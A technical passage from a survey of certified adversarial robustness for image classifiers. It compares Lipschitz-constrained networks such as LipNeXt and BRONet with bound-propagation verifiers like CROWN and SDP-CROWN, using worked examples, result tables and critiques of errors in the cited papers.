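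MaxMin avoids the loss without any local information. It groups the neurons in pairs and replaces each pair $(v_1, v_2)$ with its maximum and minimum. A two-layer MaxMin network can compute the absolute value. The first layer sends $x$ to $(x, -x)/\sqrt2$, MaxMin turns this into $(|x|, -|x|)/\sqrt2$, and a second layer with weights $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ returns $|x|$. Both layers have norm 1, so the product of the norms is exactly the Lipschitz constant of $|x|$.

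*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) shows that MaxMin is a rotated absolute value. Rotating the pair $(v_1, v_2)$ by 45 degrees gives the coordinates $(v_1 - v_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt2$. Taking the absolute value of the first and rotating back gives the maximum and the minimum. None of these steps can increase a distance, and wherever MaxMin is differentiable, it preserves the length of every small change. ReLU, by contrast, erases any change to a dead neuron.

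This advantage doesn't rule out ReLU. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any scalar function with the same constant on a closed, bounded set. Each residual layer subtracts a suitably scaled ReLU term from its input, so a change that the ReLU erases still passes through the skip connection.

An orthogonal weight matrix, one with $W^{\mathsf T}W = I$, leaves the ball's radius unchanged. To learn such matrices, a network can compute them from unconstrained parameters. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses the map

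$$W = I - 2\theta(\theta^{\mathsf T}\theta)^{-1}\theta^{\mathsf T},$$

where $\theta$ is a matrix of parameters with linearly independent columns. The map splits a vector into a part within the span of those columns and a part perpendicular to it, then reverses the sign of the first part. By Pythagoras' theorem, the length stays the same. Ordinary gradient descent can change $\theta$ freely, and $W$ remains orthogonal.

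Convolutions need more care, because making each filter's weights orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. A Fourier transform turns a convolution with wrap-around edges into a separate small matrix for each frequency, so one solution is to make each of these matrices orthogonal. Other constructions work directly on the filters. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of such layers, reports a slowdown of about 10% compared with ordinary convolutions on ImageNet.

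The early results favoured MaxMin strongly. On CIFAR-10 with 6C2F, Huang and colleagues list these certified accuracies:

| Method | With ReLU (%) | With MaxMin (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GloRo, global ball only | 49.3 | 58.4 |
| Orthogonal layers from the Cayley transform | – | 59.2 |
| Local bound | 54.3 | 60.7 |

The Cayley transform, which Trockman and Kolter applied to convolutions in 2021, also maps unconstrained parameters to orthogonal matrices. Changing the activation improved GloRo by 9.1 points, while local information added only 2.3 points once the network used MaxMin.

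MaxMin has no constant region, so Huang and colleagues create one by capping the maximum at a learned upper threshold and keeping the minimum from falling below a learned lower one. If the box shows that an output stays at its threshold, the method deletes the corresponding column of the next weight matrix.

A tighter global bound can also match or exceed these figures. Fazlyab and colleagues extended their splitting of the ReLU to many layers by taking norms of products of successive weight matrices, which captures some of the interaction between layers. They trained a 6C2F network with a loss that directly rewards larger certified radii, keeping the ReLUs and using no box, and certified 64.2% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet they certified 18.0%, below the 20.7% of Huang and colleagues' ReLU network. They doubt that localised Lipschitz bounds have an advantage over other local methods, which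 can be more accurate for a similar amount of computation, but they name localising their own bound as future work.

### The highest certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

Later networks use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal layers and have many more weights than 6C2F, which has about 2 million. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt appears to have the highest deterministic L2 results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues report for their own and earlier networks. BRONet uses block reflector layers, and AOL uses nearly orthogonal layers.

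| Network | Weights (millions) | Accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Certified at 72/255 (%) | Certified at 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large (2022) | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| Block reflector layers, extra images | 68 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
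| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The extra images come from a diffusion model, which generates images resembling the training data. They raise certified accuracy at 36/255 by 7.7 points for the 68-million-weight network with block reflector layers. This gain is much larger than the 0.6 points that separate BRONet from the smaller LipNeXt. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement showing that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy. Differences from the 54.3% or 60.7% reported in 2021 therefore reflect network size and training data as well as the choice of layers.

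The ranking also depends on the radius. Without extra images, AOL certifies more than LipNeXt at 108/255, but it has much lower ordinary accuracy.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt network with 2 billion weights reached 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million weights and trained with generated images, reached 40.7% certified accuracy at the same radius. The difference is larger at radius 1, where a separately trained LipNeXt network reached 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, an earlier residual design with 51 million weights.

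LipNeXt can be large partly because it trains orthogonal matrices with less computation. It updates each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, rather than computing the matrix from other parameters. The exact rotation is a matrix exponential, which Hu and colleagues approximate with the first few terms of its series because the updates are small. The errors accumulate, so at the end of every epoch they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

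The network also replaces convolutions with shifts that move some channels by one pixel. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Their proof relies on an unproved equality, and the theorem fails for kernels as large as the image. For example, a 2-by-2 kernel with entries −½, ½, ½ and ½ preserves the length of every 2-by-2 image. The theorem does hold for kernels no wider than half the image. A distance-preserving kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If such a kernel had two or more nonzero entries, shifting it by the offset between the first and last would leave exactly one nonzero product, so the kernel and its shifted copy would not be perpendicular.

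Certificates for these networks rely on the matrices remaining orthogonal in the computer's arithmetic. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. If each of 32 blocks had a norm of 1.001 instead of 1, the product of the norms would be about 1.03, and a certificate that assumed 1 would give a radius about 3% too large.

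### Why these networks do not use a box

LipNeXt certifies images from its global Lipschitz constant and uses no box. Brau and colleagues describe the same kind of certificate for networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant, a family that includes BRONet. This certificate needs no intervals for the hidden neurons.

With square orthogonal matrices and ordinary MaxMin activations, adding BCP's box would change nothing. Suppose the ball and the box both have radius $\varepsilon$ around the activations of one layer, as they do at the input. Every row $w$ of the next matrix has L2 norm 1, so the row-norm rule gives each neuron a radius of $\varepsilon$. Interval arithmetic gives $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which is at least $\varepsilon$, so BCP keeps $\varepsilon$.

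MaxMin preserves this radius. If two neurons have intervals $a_1 \pm \varepsilon$ and $a_2 \pm \varepsilon$, their maximum lies within $\varepsilon$ of $\max(a_1, a_2)$ and their minimum within $\varepsilon$ of $\min(a_1, a_2)$. The box again has radius $\varepsilon$ around the unperturbed activations and contains the whole ball. By induction, this holds in every layer, so intersecting the ball with the box in the penultimate layer removes nothing, and there are no constant neurons to delete.

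A box can help slightly more with LipNeXt's own activation, which takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and passes the rest on unchanged. An absolute value cannot be negative, so a box could cut off part of the ball for neurons within $\varepsilon$ of zero. But this at most halves a neuron's radius, from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/2$, and interval arithmetic in the next layer then gives a tighter bound than the row-norm rule only if the L1 norm of the weight row is below 2. In the earlier orthogonal matrix for 1,024 neurons, every row has an L1 norm of 32.

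## Linear bounds that hold on the ball instead of its enclosing box

BCP and the methods derived from it carry a set forward through the layers and discard information about which activations vary together. Linear bound propagation works backwards from the margin, replacing one layer at a time until it has a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin on the perturbation set. The function's minimum over this set is easy to compute.

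### A lower and an upper line for every ReLU

The version known as CROWN comes from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Suppose that a neuron's input $v$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU equals $v$, and if $u \le 0$, it equals zero. For an unstable neuron, two lines enclose it:

$$\alpha v \;\le\; \max(0, v) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(v - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

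The upper line joins the points $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$ of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope from 0 to 1 is valid.

Let the margin be $c\cdot\max(0, v) + \beta$, where $v$ now contains the inputs of all the neurons in the last hidden layer. A lower bound on the margin needs the lower line wherever $c_i$ is positive and the upper line wherever it is negative. This gives a linear function $g\cdot v + h + \beta$, with slopes $g$ and an offset $h$. Substituting $v = Wz + b$ turns it into a linear function of the previous layer's activations $z$, with coefficients $W^{\mathsf T}g$. The same two steps then remove the previous ReLU layer, and so on back to the input. If the final function is $G\cdot x' + H$, its minimum over the L2 ball around $x$ is

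$$G\cdot x + H - \varepsilon\,\|G\|_2 .$$

Positive and negative contributions to $G$ can cancel before the norm is taken, which interval arithmetic doesn't allow. If all neurons are always active, both lines coincide with the ReLU and the bound is exact. Linear bounds therefore give the true radii (1, 1) in the earlier network with two rotations between two diagonal matrices, where BCP's final box has radii (1, 100).

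The method needs an interval for every neuron before drawing the lines. It can compute these intervals by treating each neuron's input as the output of a shorter network and running the same backward procedure twice, once for the lower limit and once for the upper. This takes much more computation than BCP's two boxes. Zhang and colleagues report that it takes about a minute on one CPU core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, used the same slope for both lines. Choosing the lower slope separately for each neuron raised the certified radius by up to 26%.

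A later version, α-CROWN, treats the slopes $\alpha$ as parameters and improves them by gradient ascent. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on systems controlled by neural networks, describes such linear bounds as the basis of state-of-the-art verification. They can be about as tight as the bounds from a linear program, but can still be computed efficiently on a GPU.

### Where the box enters

The final minimisation uses the exact L2 ball, but the earlier ReLU bounds use a box. Each pair of lines bounds one neuron's ReLU over that neuron's interval, so the combined bound for a layer has to hold on the whole box formed by these intervals, including corners that the L2 perturbation can't reach.

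Chiu and colleagues illustrate this with the function $-\max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2)$ on the unit disc around the origin. Both intervals run from −1 to 1, so the upper line for each ReLU is $\tfrac12 x_i + \tfrac12$. The linear bound is

$$-\tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - 1 .$$

The lower bound touches the function at the corner (1, 1) of the square, where both equal −2, but this corner lies outside the disc. Since $\max(0, x_i) = \tfrac12 x_i + \tfrac12|x_i|$, the function differs from its linear part by $-\tfrac12(|x_1| + |x_2|)$. On the disc, this difference is at least $-\tfrac12\sqrt2 \approx -0.707$, so the bound's offset can rise from −1 to $-\tfrac12\sqrt2$ without changing the slopes.

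The final bound improves by less than this factor of $\sqrt2$ because it also includes the linear part's minimum on the disc, −0.707. The lower bound on the function rises from −1.707 to −1.414, which is the function's true minimum. With 100 neurons instead of two, the offset would rise from −50 to −5 and the final bound from −55 to −10. The offset would improve by a factor of $\sqrt{100} = 10$, the largest possible ratio of the distance from the center to a box's corner to the ball's radius, while the final bound would improve by a factor of 5.5.

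Better slopes can't remove this loss as long as the lines have to hold on the box. Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that, for L-infinity perturbations, the standard construction is essentially optimal among methods that relax each neuron separately, but this optimality doesn't carry over to an L2 ball.

### Recomputing the offset on the ball

SDP-CROWN, the method of Chiu and colleagues, keeps the slopes that linear bound propagation finds on the box and recomputes the offset for the ball. Let a layer's ReLU inputs $v$ lie within distance $\rho$ of their unperturbed values $a$. The theorem states that for any slopes $g$ and any $\lambda > 0$,

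$$c\cdot\max(0, v) \;\ge\; g\cdot v + h(\lambda) \qquad \text{whenever } \|v - a\|_2 \le \rho,$$

with the offset

$$h(\lambda) = -\tfrac12\left(\lambda\big(\rho^2 - \|a\|_2^2\big) + \tfrac1\lambda\,\|\varphi\|_2^2\right), \qquad \varphi_i = \min\big(c_i - g_i - \lambda a_i,\;\; g_i + \lambda a_i,\;\; 0\big).$$

The name comes from semidefinite programming, which the paper uses to derive the formula. A Lagrange multiplier, the tool that reduced BCP's final margin problem to one unknown, gives the same result more directly. Inside the ball, $\|v-a\|_2^2 - \rho^2$ is at most zero, so

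$$c\cdot\max(0, v) - g\cdot v \;\ge\; c\cdot\max(0, v) - g\cdot v + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|v-a\|_2^2 - \rho^2\right).$$

The right-hand side can be minimised over each coordinate separately. For $v_i \ge 0$, the terms that depend on $v_i$ are $(c_i - g_i - \lambda a_i)v_i + \tfrac\lambda2 v_i^2$. Their minimum is zero if $c_i - g_i - \lambda a_i \ge 0$, and $-(c_i - g_i - \lambda a_i)^2/(2\lambda)$ otherwise. For $v_i \le 0$, the same calculation applies with $-v_i$ as the variable and $g_i + \lambda a_i$ as its coefficient. The smaller of the two minima is $-\varphi_i^2/(2\lambda)$. Adding these values and the constant terms gives $h(\lambda)$.

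When the method bounds a margin, it adds only one parameter, $\lambda$, per layer. Any positive $\lambda$ gives a sound bound, as in BCP's margin problem. The experiments used 300 steps of a gradient method to tune the slopes and $\lambda$ jointly.

The formula becomes simpler if the ball is centred at zero. Then $\varphi_i = \min(c_i - g_i, g_i, 0)$ no longer depends on $\lambda$, and the best choice is $\lambda = \|\varphi\|_2/\rho$. With the slopes found on the box, $\varphi$ is just the negative part of $g$, so the two offsets are

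$$h_{\text{box}} = -\rho\,\|\min(g, 0)\|_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_{\text{ball}} = -\rho\,\|\min(g, 0)\|_2 .$$

An L2 norm has replaced the L1 norm. In the two-neuron example, $g = (-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, so the L1 norm is 1 and the L2 norm is 0.707. For a zero-centred ball, Chiu and colleagues prove that no larger offset is valid with the same slopes. The improvement is at most a factor of $\sqrt n$, which requires $n$ equal negative slopes. A later passage in the paper gives the factor as "at least" $\sqrt n$, but the proven result is only "at most".

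The ball's radius can be computed from the product of spectral norms. The formula printed for the centres multiplies the weight matrices without applying the ReLUs between them, so the resulting ball can miss reachable points. An ordinary forward pass gives the correct centres.

### The bounds on one small network

A three-layer example in the paper's appendix allows a direct comparison with BCP. The network has no biases, the input is $x = (1, 1)$, the perturbation radius is $\varepsilon = 1$, and the weights are

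$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_3 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every permitted input has non-negative entries, so the first ReLU layer changes nothing. The second layer's inputs are $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$, and the network's output is $-|x_1 - x_2|$. Its minimum over the disc is $-\sqrt2$.

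| Method | Lower bound on the output |
|---|---|
| Box alone (IBP) | −4 |
| Ball alone | −2.83 |
| BCP | −2.83 |
| Linear bounds with intervals from interval arithmetic | −2 |
| Linear bounds with intervals from row norms | −1.41 |
| SDP-CROWN | −1.41 |
| True minimum | −1.41 |

Chiu and colleagues report the −2 and SDP-CROWN's −1.41. The other values follow from each method's rules and are not in their paper.

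- **Box alone:** The second-layer inputs range from −2 to 2. After the ReLU, both neurons can reach 2, which gives −4.
- **Ball alone:** The spectral norms of the first two layers are 1 and 2, so the penultimate ball has radius 2. The last row has norm $\sqrt2$, which gives $-2\sqrt2$.
- **BCP:** The row norms narrow the second-layer intervals to $\pm\sqrt2$. After the ReLU, the worst corner of the box is $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$, which lies exactly on the surface of the ball. Intersecting the two sets removes neither one's worst point, and the bound stays at $-2\sqrt2$.
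- **Linear bounds:** With intervals of $\pm2$, the upper lines are $\tfrac12v_i + 1$, so the output is at least $-\tfrac12(v_1 + v_2) - 2$. The two inputs always add up to zero, which leaves −2. With intervals of $\pm\sqrt2$, the offset is $-\sqrt2$.
- **SDP-CROWN:** It keeps the slopes of $-\tfrac12$ and uses the ball of radius 2. The offset is $-2 \times 0.707 = -\sqrt2$.

BCP loses a factor of two because its final set allows both neurons to be positive at once, although one neuron's input is always the negative of the other's. Deleting constant neurons, as Huang and colleagues do, would not help because every hidden neuron can vary. If the output had a bias of 1.5, only the methods that give a lower bound of −1.41 would certify the input.

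The example favours SDP-CROWN less than the published comparison suggests. The −2 comes from interval arithmetic, which the paper uses "for simplicity". Linear bound propagation normally computes its own intervals. Here it would express the second-layer inputs exactly as $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ and obtain bounds of $\pm\sqrt2$, so ordinary linear bounds would also reach the true minimum.

### Why the ball still needs a box

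Outside the zero-centred case, the ball can give a worse offset than the box. For example, a single neuron with unperturbed input $m \ge \rho$ is always active. If $c = g = -1$, the box gives an offset of zero because the ReLU is the identity there, while the best offset from the theorem is $-\rho^2/(4m)$, which is −0.125 for $m = 2$ and $\rho = 1$.

The loss can be much larger if the ball is loose. In the earlier network with only two diagonal matrices, the second layer's inputs are (2, 2) at $x$, with true radii (1, 1), but the ball has radius 100. With $c = g = (-1, 0)$, the ball's offset is −98 because the ball includes points where the first input is as low as −98. In the box, this input stays between 1 and 3, so the correct offset is again zero.

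For given slopes, both offsets are sound, so a program can keep the larger one. Chiu and colleagues describe a tighter bound that uses both the ball and the box. It adds the condition that each neuron's output lies on or below its upper line, with a separate multiplier $\tau_i$ for each neuron. The resulting linear function needs to be valid only on the intersection of the ball and the box. This applies BCP's idea at the ReLUs, where BCP itself intersects only boxes.

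The formula printed for this extension is valid only if every interval contains zero, as its proof assumes. For a neuron whose input ranges from 1 to 3, it would allow the false conclusion that the output is at least 2.95. Using the exact line $\max(0, v) = v$ as the upper line for always-active neurons avoids this error.

The extension also replaces the ball with an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the neuron axes. Such an ellipsoid remains a valid outer bound after the ReLU, because the ReLU does not increase any coordinate's distance from the centre. The method multiplies the half-axes by the weights, takes the norm of each resulting row, and enlarges these norms by a common factor until the ellipsoid contains the whole image. In the network with two diagonal matrices, this recovers the true radii. If the layers also rotate, a thin tilted ellipse has to fit inside an axis-aligned one,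 and most of the advantage disappears.

The paper illustrates the intersection by applying a matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) to the unit disc. The box has radii 0.71 and 1.58. The method's formula gives an ellipse with half-axes 0.85 and 1.90, which cuts off all four corners of the box. The paper instead gives half-axes of 0.55 and 1.94, which cannot be right because the first coordinate reaches 0.71.

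### Results on networks with small Lipschitz constants

Chiu and colleagues compared verifiers on the first 200 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The largest network, ConvLarge, has four convolutional and three fully connected layers, about 65,000 neurons and 2.5 million weights. The MNIST network in the table, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), has two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

| Method | ConvLarge, CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | Time | MLP, MNIST, radius 1 | Time |
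|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 s | 1.5% | 1.2 s |
| β-CROWN | 5% | 289 s | 36% | 302 s |
| BICCOS | 6% | 282 s | 38% | 198 s |
| GCP-CROWN | 6% | 286 s | 41% | 173 s |
| Ball alone | 47.5% | 1.2 s | 29% | 0.02 s |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s | 32.5% | 2.5 s |
| Full semidefinite method | – | – | 53% | 0.3 h |
| PGD accuracy | 72.5% | – | 54% | – |

Times are averages per image, except for the ball, where they are the total time to compute the Lipschitz constant. β-CROWN adds branch-and-bound to α-CROWN. It splits the problem into cases in which an unstable neuron is on or off, then bounds each case. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS add further linear constraints that link several neurons.

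On ConvLarge, SDP-CROWN closes 16 percentage points of the 25-point gap between the ball's certified accuracy and PGD accuracy. Branch-and-bound barely helps α-CROWN there, even with almost five minutes per image. Splitting a few neurons at a time makes little progress when the box leaves too many of them unstable.

These networks suit the ball better than the box because Chiu and colleagues retrained all of them with a penalty on their spectral norms, to make certification at these radii possible. They first trained each network in the ordinary way, then trained a new copy to reproduce its predictions while keeping the spectral norms small. This lowered accuracy on MNIST, where the MLP classifies only 79% of the images correctly. They did not train the networks to keep boxes narrow, so α-CROWN's 2.5% reflects the choice of networks as well as the method.

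Tightening the global Lipschitz constant gives smaller gains than SDP-CROWN. LipSDP, which computes such a constant by semidefinite programming, raised certified accuracy on the MLP only from 29% to 30.5%. On a smaller convolutional MNIST network at radius 0.3, LipSDP reached 78.5%, compared with 77.5% for the plain product and 81.5% for SDP-CROWN. SDP-CROWN gains more because its linear bounds depend on which neurons are active near each image.

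The comparison did not include BCP, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement over the ball could have come from an intersection that takes little compute. The certified accuracies also can't be compared with BCP's published ones, because ConvLarge's radius of 8/255 is less than a quarter of the 36/255 that Lee and colleagues used, and with only 200 images, a percentage near 50 has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

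In this form, SDP-CROWN is also too slow for training. At 73 seconds per image, one pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take 42 days. BCP took less than a minute with a network of the same depth.

### What full semidefinite verification adds

On the MLP, SDP-CROWN is well behind GCP-CROWN and far behind the full semidefinite method, which nearly reaches PGD accuracy. The full method treats the products of all pairs of inputs and activations as unknowns in one large matrix. An L2 ball limits a sum of squares, which is a linear condition on the entries of this matrix, so the method can describe the ball without a box. The ReLU conditions become linear in the same way.

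For an actual input, the matrix is the outer product of one vector with itself, so it has rank one. Requiring rank one would make the problem exact but as hard as before. The relaxation requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues, which makes the problem convex.

The matrix records how each pair of neurons varies together, whereas SDP-CROWN has one multiplier per layer. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that early semidefinite bounds were significantly tighter than norm-based ones, especially for shallow networks, but took much more computation. Solving time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. According to Chiu and colleagues, even the best solvers are impractical above about 10,000 neurons. In their comparison, the full method finished only on the MLP.

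Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, use an intermediate relaxation that keeps only selected products and imposes the eigenvalue condition on 2-by-2 blocks. They also run slower verifiers only for the wrong classes that faster ones leave undecided. On a fully connected MNIST network, this matched the accuracy of a semidefinite verifier in up to 86% less time. Their method handles L-infinity boxes, and they have not tested it on L2 balls.

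### Keeping the tilted ellipsoid

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to SDP-CROWN that uses a box, an upright ellipsoid and a tilted ellipsoid together. The paper identifies two sources of looseness in SDP-CROWN. SDP-CROWN encloses a layer's tilted image in an upright ellipsoid, and it uses slopes chosen for the box, which may not be the best ones for a smaller set. The new method keeps the tilted image as an additional constraint and optimises the slopes freely along with the offset.

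The tilted image allows a separate multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each neuron. In the first layer, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the ReLU inputs by $W\delta$. The offset then depends on the largest possible value of

$$\sum_i \lambda_i (W\delta)_i^2 \qquad\text{for } \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon,$$

which is $\varepsilon^2$ times the largest eigenvalue of $M = W^{\mathsf T}\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)W$. Computing this exactly at every optimisation step would be too slow. SDP-CROWN's shortcut amounts to replacing the eigenvalue with $\|W\|_2^2\max_i\lambda_i$, which ignores the directions in which $W$ stretches little.

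The new method uses Gershgorin's theorem instead. The largest eigenvalue of $M$ is at most

$$\max_i\Big(M_{ii} + \sum_{j\ne i}\frac{s_j}{s_i}\,|M_{ij}|\Big)$$

for any positive scaling factors $s_i$, which the method also optimises. Suppose $W = \mathrm{diag}(10, 0.1)$ and only the second multiplier is nonzero, with $\lambda_2 = 1$. The largest eigenvalue is 0.01, and the Gershgorin bound finds it exactly, whereas the spectral-norm shortcut gives 100. For general matrices the bound can be loose. It suits convolutions, because two inputs interact in $M$ only if some filter window covers both. With a 4-by-4 filter, each input position interacts with at most a 7-by-7 neighbourhood.

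Without branch-and-bound, the new method certified 2 to 11.5 percentage points more images than SDP-CROWN on the nine networks from the 2025 comparison. Certified accuracy rose from 63.5% to 66.5% on ConvLarge and from 32.5% to 44% on the MLP. Adding branch-and-bound raised these results to 70.5% and 49.5%, leaving ConvLarge two points below its PGD accuracy. The method used the ordinary propagated ball on these networks, which was already nearly tight, so the gains without branch-and-bound come from the freely optimised slopes.

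The MLP results conflict with the earlier ones. The new PGD accuracy is 50.5%, but the full semidefinite method had supposedly certified 53% of the images. Chiu and colleagues state that they used the same networks, radii and settings. If they also used the same 200 images, at least five would have to be both provably robust and successfully attacked, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

The improvement is larger on five networks trained without a penalty on their Lipschitz constants. The second column gives the product of the spectral norms, and the last five columns give percentages.

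| Network and radius | Product of norms | Ball alone | SDP-CROWN | New method | New method with branch-and-bound | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-small NOR, 0.15 | 1,132 | 0 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| MNIST, CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 514 | 0 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR, 8/255 | 325 | 0 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 632 | 0 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
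| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 446 | 0 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |

The ball alone certifies no images on these networks, which confirms how much the earlier comparison depended on retraining. SDP-CROWN with its box extension still certifies some, but on CNN-A-Adv it certifies fewer than BICCOS, which reaches 13.5%. In these experiments, the new method applied the tilted ellipsoid only to the first layer. In a separate test, free slopes, the tilted ellipsoid and the optimised scaling factors each tightened the average margin bounds.

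The gains on CIFAR-10 take more time. On an RTX 4090, the new method took 25 seconds per image for CNN-A-Adv, or 49 with branch-and-bound, while SDP-CROWN took 8. On ConvLarge, however, the new method was faster, at 8 seconds compared with 39 for SDP-CROWN.

CNN-A-Adv classifies 70.5% of the 200 images correctly without perturbation, and the new method with branch-and-bound certifies 49% at a radius close to the usual 36/255. That 49% is close to BCP's best result on CIFAR-10, although CNN-A-Adv was not trained for certification.
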